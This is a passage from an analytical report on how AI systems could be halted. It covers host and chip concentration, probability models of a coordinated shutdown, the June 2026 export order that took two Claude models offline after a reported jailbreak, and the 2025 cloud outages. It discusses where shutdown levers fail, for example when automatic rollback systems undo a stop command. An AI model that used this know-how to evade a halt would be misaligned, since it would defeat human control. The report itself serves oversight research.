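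Legal ownership is the slowest of these forms of control. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and other data centres serve as security for loans. An investor who wanted to stop a model would probably have to wait for a missed payment and go to court, whereas a host could do it through an administrator with the right password. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and that they closed the first $35 billion of funding in June 2026.

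Anthropic has also begun to buy chips, a change that could eventually end the hosts' power over a developer. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. The plan for 2026 was 1 gigawatt, or about 600,000 chips, which Epoch AI expected to be 10% to 20% of the year's production. But the chips appear to be going into a data centre that another company, Fluidstack, is developing with Anthropic. A developer that owns its chips can still depend on another company for the building, electricity and staff.

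### Chip companies and the map of reported ties

Chip design and manufacture are more concentrated than hosting. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and more than 66% of the computing capacity. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them.

Both companies control only new supply, but fast growth makes that control more powerful. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If it triples again over the next year, two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year will come from chips that have not yet reached customers. TSMC could prevent most of that new capacity by closing its factories today, though chips already in the pipeline would still arrive.

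Cen and colleagues instead measured concentration by mapping reported relationships between organisations. They searched Google month by month for news of deals involving 36 large model developers, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, confirming 45 in full and finding a mistake in one. They could not check the other four because of problems with the sources.

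Computing and hardware was the most concentrated part of the map, with 740 companies and a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of 0.054. The index is the sum of every company's squared share, so two companies with half each would score 0.5. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, which is about 18 for computing and hardware. AI models had 1,204 companies and scored 0.036, equivalent to about 28 equal companies.

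The figure of eighteen companies is based on shares of reported ties, not shares of chips, so it may overstate how many companies would have to be persuaded. A start-up that rents a few chips adds one tie, and so does OpenAI when it rents a whole data centre. A deal reported in five different months can count five times. Google adds no ties when it runs its own models on its own TPUs, because the map treats it as a single organisation. The map therefore leaves out much of what the largest owner does with its chips.

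Epoch AI's ownership figures allow a rough comparison with the map. Google has a quarter of the world's capacity, which contributes 0.25 squared, or 0.0625, to the index. That is more than the map's whole index. Meta's tenth adds 0.01. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have about 36% between them, which adds at least 0.043 whatever their individual shares. The total is at least 0.116, so ownership is at least as concentrated as it would be with nine equal owners. The two indexes cover somewhat different companies, since the map includes those that make or buy chips as well as those that host them. But Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration than counting ties.

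They also conclude that concentration is rising across the whole map, but their evidence is mixed. The busiest tenth of companies has a growing share of the ties. However, the equivalent number of equal companies has also been rising, which by their definition means a more even spread.

The map is more useful for finding dependencies that don't appear in ownership figures. Crusoe, for example, ranks third when Cen and colleagues sort organisations by how close they are to the supplying end of the chain. A list of chip owners would not show that Crusoe matters at Abilene.

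### Five hosts compared with fifty

Suppose five equal hosts run all of a country's AI, and each would agree to a proposed halt with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With fifty equal hosts, it falls to 0.5%. Each of the fifty would have to be about 99% likely to agree for the chance of unanimous agreement to reach 59%.

This looks like a decisive advantage for having few hosts, but it depends on needing every one of them.

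| Capacity the halt must cover | Chance of success with 5 hosts | Chance of success with 50 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 92% | 99% |
| At least 90% | 59% | 62% |
| All of it | 59% | 0.5% |

If a halt only needs to stop 80% of the country's AI capacity, it is more likely to succeed with fifty equal-sized hosts than with five. With five, one refusal leaves a fifth of the capacity running, and a second makes the halt fail. Among fifty hosts, about five will probably refuse, and the halt still works if ten do. Having fewer hosts helps only when a small amount of remaining capacity could do serious harm or take over the work of the systems that stopped.

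Real hosts would not decide independently, since they compete for the same customers. If one refuses, the others become more likely to refuse, and agreement may spread in the same way. Either effect makes the hosts more likely to all agree or all refuse than the table shows, which could help or hinder a halt.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose an attacker tries to disable every host, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. As in the earlier example of shared and private hosts, the average loss is the same whether there are five hosts or fifty, here a tenth of the country's AI. With five hosts, there is an 8% chance of losing at least two-fifths of the capacity and about one chance in 2,200 of losing at least four-fifths. With fifty, the chance of losing at least two-fifths is about one in 40 million. But five hosts also have a 59% chance of getting through the attack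 with no losses, compared with 0.5% for fifty.

A shared component removes most of the protection that fifty hosts provide. Suppose all the hosts use the same software, and there is a 1% chance of a fault in it that stops everything. The chance of losing at least four-fifths of the capacity is then about 1.05% with five hosts and 1% with fifty. Nvidia's software is a plausible example, since Nvidia chips supply about two-thirds of the world's AI capacity and need compatible software from Nvidia. A bad update could affect many hosts at once, although Google's TPUs would probably keep running.

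A government with authority over all the hosts changes the odds of a halt in a similar way. If it orders a halt with probability 0.9 and every host obeys, the chance of success is 90% whether there are five hosts or fifty. The number of hosts matters only if some might disobey. If each host independently obeys the order with probability 0.99, the chance of a complete halt is 86% with five hosts and 54% with fifty. If the hosts are divided between two governments, each of which independently gives the order with probability 0.9, the chance is 81% even if every host obeys.

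The United States government is probably best placed to order hosts to stop running AI systems. The five largest chip owners are all American, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 has ended up in the country. One government order could replace the separate decisions of five hosts, or of fifty. If the order were mistaken or forged, every host that obeyed it would stop at the same time, so having fifty hosts instead of five would help little.

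## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. No government had previously forced a developer to withdraw a model from general use. The order went to Anthropic, and the cloud hosts acted only at its request. The case was therefore more a test of the government's power over a developer than of the hosts' power to shut off a model.

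Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

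### From a phone call to a shutdown

Soon after Fable 5's release on June 9, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

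An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

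Anthropic posted a suspension notice at 8:50 p.m., which appears in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its own at 9:26 p.m., according to the timestamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). By about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, users had lost access to Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days.

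### Eighteen days offline

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. They requested his evidence and asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On June 23 the legal software company Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the government (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

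Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, when he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), extended the exemption to "deemed exports", meaning access by foreign nationals inside the United States. Listed organisations presumably did not have to sort their staff by nationality, which Anthropic had been unable to do two weeks earlier.

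The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming, and some users complained that the model was worse after its return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news article from a publication whose co-author Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

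### An export law applied to an online service

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. Under the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce can tell a company, privately and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce has used these notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this notice's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

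The provisions Lutnick cited fit that breadth badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick did not say which such use he feared. Another provision allows interim controls on emerging technology. The House members asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and the public, as they believed the statute required.

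A harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's customers only sent questions and received answers over the internet, while the weights stayed in the data centre. If Commerce had controlled only the weights, ordinary customers could have kept using the model. The restriction would have fallen mainly on Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

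To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also has to show that Anthropic "releases" its technology when it lets them use the model. The department's own rules make that difficult. In 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Commerce might reply that enough access is almost as good as a copy because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers.

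The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction doesn't count, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either.

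Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to build, say, software for a cyberattack. The user plainly receives the answer, so there would be no dispute over whether it was released to them. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Export controls had traditionally not covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

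No court settled these questions. Legion dropped its suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Doubts about the order's legality did not delay it, because Anthropic complied before disputing it. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had already filed to sell shares to the public, so it had little reason to argue first.

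### What the jailbreak showed

The government did not publish its evidence. Its account comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI and crypto "czar". Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He also said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they had not passed the bar Mythos had set.

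Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, summarized the technique as "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She told Axios that people defending software need to ask AI models exactly this kind of question.

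In a later, less dismissive account, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, a detail missing from its first statement. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

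Anthropic ran those tests itself and chose its own reviewer, but outsiders can try the same tasks on the models it named. The government offered no comparable evidence. Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what the jailbreak produced.

The government still had reason to worry. Fable 5 is a powerful hacking model behind a set of filters, and a small hole in the filters is alarming if larger ones might exist. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a larger one, a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and it relied on monitoring to catch attackers when that happened. The underlying disagreement was whether a company should sell such a model when it expects the filters to fail one day.

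The government may have had other motives. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the June order was connected to that dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to more foreign organisations than the government had approved. Amazon's warning may have sped up a decision that some officials already wanted.

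### Amazon as investor, host and informant

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with computing, and sells its models to AWS customers. It therefore stood to lose from a shutdown, and its motives are unclear. The account of Jassy's calls comes from two people familiar with the company. Amazon said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

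Heim and colleagues, among others, have proposed that hosts police AI by detecting dangerous activity in their customers' use of computing. Amazon, however, learned about the jailbreak by trying out a product it was selling. It could have stopped offering Fable 5 to its customers, but instead it reported the problem to the developer and the government. When AWS did withdraw the model, it said it was doing so at Anthropic's request.

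When Fable 5 launched, AWS (2026) announced two ways for its customers to use it. One was the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and where it could presumably shut the model off without help. The other was Bedrock, which AWS runs. For Bedrock, Anthropic "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, AWS wrote in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS told customers they could keep using every other model.

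The other large resellers also complied. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming assistant on June 12 but kept the other Claude models running (GitHub, 2026). Google Cloud had sold Fable 5 since its release (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). On June 30 Anthropic promised to "re-enable" the model on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so both had evidently switched it off. The model was available again on Amazon Bedrock on July 1, when Classmethod tested it (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

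These companies stopped accepting requests for one model without having to shut down any machines, and the chips could go on serving others. The withdrawal was quick and orderly partly because everyone involved wanted to comply, or at least had no reason to resist. Lutnick's letter was addressed only to Anthropic, so if a reseller had kept its copy running, Anthropic would have had to enforce its contract, or the government would have had to send another letter.

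### What users switched to

Many users only had to choose another model from a menu. But Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement for Fable 5, had errors 73 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, according to IsDown's incident list (2026). Many users switching to it at once could have caused the errors, though Opus 4.8 had had similar problems earlier in the week.

The best figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, grouped OpenRouter's traffic by the company that made each model.

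| Week | Anthropic's share | Share of Z.ai's GLM models | Total traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | about 24 |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 29 |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 32 |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 32 |

The article overstates its case when it concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the traffic Anthropic lost. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the shutdown, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and a good, cheap model would have attracted users anyway. The article's zeros for GLM are also wrong, or at least badly rounded. Its own daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic.

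Anthropic's loss looks smaller in absolute terms too. Its traffic on OpenRouter fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even after losing Fable 5, its best model, Anthropic had about a fifth more traffic than in the week before the launch.

Some users moved to open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, by the coding company Kilo, reports that one such model, MiniMax M3, became the third most popular among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the shutdown. Several hosts offer M3. Kilo sells access to open-weight models and has an interest in recommending them, but the shutdown supports its advice, since a spare model from another American developer is little protection against a government that might restrict both.

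### The documented harm

Legion's complaint is the most specific account of harm to a customer. The company was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages legal cases, and some of its programmers worked from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion lost access to a model it had a contract to use.

Organisations outside the United States lost access without warning. They included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Security Affairs. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model "switched off by a foreign government", as CXM (2026) reports. He did not say that any patient's care had suffered. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because Glasswing partners were using it to find vulnerabilities in important software. Nobody has identified an attack that succeeded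 because the partners lost access, though such a link would be hard to prove.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but later recovered, according to a news report copied in the Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. The company's share prospectus nevertheless warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

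These are modest harms for the loss of what was then one of the world's most capable models. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that businesses had not had time to integrate Fable 5 deeply. After only three days with the model, hospital staff would still remember how to work without it. The damage would have been much greater if the government had withdrawn every Claude model, including those that companies had relied on for months.

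### How far the order would reach in a wider halt

The order had authority in the sense that companies obeyed it. One department wrote to one company, and the largest cloud providers followed within hours. In stories of multipolar failure, owners refuse to stop because their rivals will take their customers. Anthropic had the same fear and strongly objected to the order, but it complied. A request to withdraw the models voluntarily had failed that afternoon, and the threat of legal penalties was what changed between 1 p.m. and 10 p.m.

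The letter covered only one underlying model, sold in two forms, and left every competitor running. According to Anthropic's tests, even the abilities in Amazon's report remained available from several other models, including one made in China. Commerce could have sent similar letters to OpenAI, Google and the other American developers, and perhaps had most of the leading American models offline by the weekend. This would have taken a handful of letters, about as many as stopping the models through the biggest hosts. But no developer can recall an open-weight model already on customers' machines. To stop those copies, the government would have to go through the hosts or the owners of the machines.

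The order also let Fable 5 keep running and restricted only who could have access to it. Anthropic spent the next two weeks building and testing new safeguards for the model, and researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried both the old safeguards and the new ones. This approach makes sense if the danger comes from foreign hackers, but an export licence would be poorly suited to the problem if the danger were the model itself, working inside its developer's data centre for the developer's American staff.

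Anthropic and its resellers removed only the two Claude models in the letter. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off every American customer because Anthropic had no way to sort customers by citizenship. It could sort them by location, and according to Axios it already blocked access from hostile countries.

Export law gives Commerce power over foreign access, and the order became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. A developer that verifies its customers' citizenship could keep serving Americans under a similar order. If developers adopt such checks to protect themselves from another sudden loss of business, the same kind of order will cut off fewer users.

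Users could bear eighteen days without a three-day-old model because substitutes were running the whole time. A halt of all advanced AI would remove those substitutes, so the June order is weak evidence that society could cope with a general halt, and no evidence that it could cope with a long one.

The order shows how easily someone could shut off access to AI models by mistake. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, NATO lost access because of a misunderstanding between a phone call on Thursday and a letter on Friday. The affected customers had no chance to object beforehand.

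### Licensing without a licensing law

The government now has a say in releases as well as withdrawals. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing for government research. In a June 30 post copied by Agentpedia, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5 for release".

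OpenAI was not under an order but accepted similar limits. Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released the model to a short list of these partners on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

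An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Someone familiar with the events had used almost the same phrase to Axios the day after the shutdown, and predicted that companies would no longer defy the White House. Refusing a voluntary test is less attractive to developers now that they have seen a Commerce Department order take two models offline on a Friday evening.

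A halt is more workable before a model's release, because nobody depends on the model yet. Control before release does not help when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous.

The European Union now has a comparable power under a published law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A market restriction is easier to apply than one based on nationality, since developers and hosts already sort customers by location, but it cuts off fewer users. If the Commission had restricted Fable 5, Europeans would have lost the model, as they did in June, while Americans kept using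 it.

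## The cloud outages of October and November 2025

Between October 20 and November 18, 2025, faults at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare each made thousands of online services unavailable for hours. The faults were accidental, but they show what happens when a large host or network suddenly stops working. People lost access to AI services, mostly because of faults in the systems around the models, not in the models themselves. Recovery took hours in all three cases, so the outages are much weaker evidence about a stop lasting weeks.

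### Amazon's blank address

The first fault was in AWS's largest region, a group of data centres in northern Virginia. Many customers and other AWS services there store information in a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. AWS changes these addresses constantly, so it uses software to update them. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and a second program puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three copies of the second program so that the work continues if one fails.

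AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the copies interfered with each other. Late on October 19, Pacific time, one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it applied the plan, a faster copy applied a much newer one and started deleting old plans. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its old one, and the faster copy deleted that old plan while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's regional address blank, and the software could not repair it.

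Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Full recovery took almost 12 hours more. A separate system manages AWS's physical servers. It keeps a lease on each server and renews the lease through regular checks that use DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented for almost two hours before they limited new work and restarted parts of the system.

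Customers' machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, according to AWS, but customers could not launch new ones. If a server's lease had run out, the machines on it could not change state, which includes shutting down, until the server got a new lease. The outage therefore seems to have left some machines running while customers could not shut them down in the ordinary way.

Users lost access to ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Perplexity named AWS as the root cause in a post quoted in Android Central's *Massive AWS outage took down the internet for several hours* (2025). A chatbot can fail this way even if its model is running normally elsewhere, because it may also need a database of accounts and past conversations.

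### Microsoft's bad backup

Azure Front Door receives internet traffic for Microsoft's customers and for many of Microsoft's own services at more than 200 sites. On October 29 it failed at sites worldwide. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, traced the failure to a sequence of changes in customers' settings. Two versions of Microsoft's control software processed the changes and together produced data that the Front Door servers could not handle.

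Microsoft releases such changes in stages and checks the servers' health at each stage. But this fault appeared only later, when the servers cleared old settings from memory, so every check passed. The bad data reached the whole network and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft keeps for emergencies. Then the main process on the servers began to crash, which stopped the affected servers from handling any traffic. Restarting that process meant reloading hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about four and a half hours.

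Microsoft first attributed the outage to a software defect that let the change bypass the safety checks, according to a review quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025). Tiwari and colleagues later wrote that the change had passed the checks. If the later account is right, enforcing the same checks more strictly would not have helped. Human error had played a larger part in a smaller outage on October 9, when the checks blocked a bad change but engineers bypassed them during a manual clean-up.

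The October 29 outage disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their machines. Microsoft's sign-in service reportedly also received its traffic through Front Door. Neither InfoQ nor Microsoft's engineers name any AI services that failed. Anyone who reached a model through Front Door would probably have lost access, although the model itself could have kept running.

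### Cloudflare's oversized file

Many websites route their visitors through Cloudflare, which delivers pages quickly and blocks attacks. One of its tools uses machine learning to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The tool relies on a file that lists the traits to look for. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine on its network.

On November 18, a change to database permissions caused the file to list many traits twice, according to Cloudflare (2025). The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. At first, only part of the database had received the change, so Cloudflare sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another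 company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

Most customers who weren't already logged in could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's bot test, which was also down. Cloudflare doesn't name any affected AI services, though users could have lost access to any chatbot behind its network.

| Outage | Time until the provider began or completed the main repair | Time until general recovery |
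|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 20 | 2 hours 37 minutes (addresses restored) | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Microsoft, October 29 | 1 hour 55 minutes (rollback began) | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 18 | 3 hours 2 minutes (correct file sent out) | 5 hours 38 minutes |

The Microsoft times are measured from 15:45 UTC, the start time in a company notice reproduced in IsDown's *Information* (2025). Customers could not change their Front Door settings for about another week.

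### How small errors spread, and why restarting is slow

All three companies had backups, but at each company the same software controlled both the backups and the machines they were meant to replace. Amazon's three copies could overwrite one another's work. Microsoft's 200 sites and Cloudflare's whole network received the same bad data within a short time. Spare machines can replace one that fails, but they offer little protection when a faulty instruction breaks them too.

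Amazon's long recovery is an example of a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the original cause has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research on 22 such failures at 11 organisations, lasting from 1.5 to 73.5 hours. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. The danger would probably be greater after a deliberate halt, when millions of customers might try to start their systems in the same hour. A host would need to restore their access gradually, and someone would have to decide whether hospitals or banks went first.

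Since the outages, the companies have made it harder for one change to reach everything at once. Microsoft slowed its releases, at least temporarily, so that each takes about 45 minutes instead of five to ten. Cloudflare's new system, Snapstone, sends out settings gradually and reverses them automatically if service gets worse. These precautions could interfere with a deliberate halt. If a host sent a stop command through such a system, the first sites to stop would register as failures, and the software might undo the command. A host would need a separate way to send a halt. Cloudflare has promised more global "kill switches", but only for individual features of its own service.

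### Outages and physical damage in 2026

Some outages in 2026 affected AI services more directly. On September 29, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models failed intermittently for about six hours in central Sweden, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. A planned update had cleared stored copies of customer information at the busiest time of day, and two other defects made the effect worse. Requests to the system that held the originals rose to about 20 times their normal level. Its machines became too busy to connect to their database, failed a health check that required the connection, and restarted automatically, which left fewer machines to handle the requests. Adding capacity didn't help, but service recovered when engineers changed the health check.

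The next evening, a backlog of postponed updates overloaded the systems that manage network gateways in 33 Azure regions. The disruption was intermittent and moved from region to region for almost six hours. Some customers lost the connection between their own buildings and Azure until the gateways went back to settings stored locally. Microsoft said its customers could have done nothing to avoid the disruption.

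A Microsoft outage in November 2026 may have been larger than the 2025 outages, but they are difficult to compare because companies and journalists count different things. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts the number of affected users in the hundreds of thousands, if not more, and lists police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. AWS publishes summaries of events that have broad and significant effects on customers, and in July 2026 the latest was still the one from October 2025.

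Haranas attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, but also links to a CRN report that drones disrupted an AWS data centre in the Middle East. Customers' work was moving elsewhere. Engineers can restore an old settings file in an afternoon, but a damaged building takes longer to repair, so customers need copies of their data at another site and enough spare machines to use them.

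### What the outages cost

*AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025), by the insurer Parametrix, estimates that the Amazon outage cost US companies between $500 million and $650 million. The estimate is based on continuous tests of more than 7,000 online services, about 30% of which had some disruption, but the report does not explain how it converted lost service into dollars. Losses were lower because the worst of the outage came during the American night. Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages, so it has an interest in persuading companies that outages are expensive.

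CyberCube (2025), which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million worldwide and expected the true figure to be near the low end. Many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage, so a shop that lost four hours of sales could have no claim. Low insured losses are therefore poor evidence that an outage did little harm.

Even $650 million is small next to the losses from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. Parametrix estimated those losses at more than $5 billion in the United States. The update supplied 21 items of data to software designed for 20, according to Actuarial Review. The same article cites a 2017 estimate by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, of $15 billion to $121 billion in losses from an extreme interruption of cloud services worldwide. Firms have since moved much more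 of their work to the cloud.

### From hours to weeks

Parametrix's estimate averages about $34 million to $45 million an hour over 14.5 hours. At that rate, a two-week outage caused by a fault in a single region would cost US companies $12 billion to $15 billion. The true cost could be much lower or much higher. Some of an outage's early losses are only delays, because many customers who can't buy something in the morning buy it in the evening. Companies would also find substitutes over two weeks. But some bills, such as payroll, can't wait that long.

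Some systems that kept working might have failed if the outages had lasted longer. On November 18, people with existing sessions in Cloudflare's access service kept working while new logins failed. In Amazon's data-analysis service, Redshift, some machines dropped out when their credentials expired, and the software that should have replaced them could not launch new ones. AWS did not finish repairing these until the morning of October 21. In an outage lasting several weeks, far more sessions and credentials would expire, so services that survived the first day might fail days later.

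People also find workarounds during outages. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for firms to ask, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services. Over a few hours, such workarounds are mainly a security problem. During a long halt of AI, they would also make the halt less complete, since staff would have weeks to find a host that was still running and their employers would have a strong reason to let them.

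The accidents are therefore good evidence about hidden dependencies and the first day of a halt, but poor evidence about whether people could bear a long one. A company that expects service to return the same day tells its staff to wait, so it doesn't need to find out whether they still know how to do the work without a computer.

### When a second cloud helps

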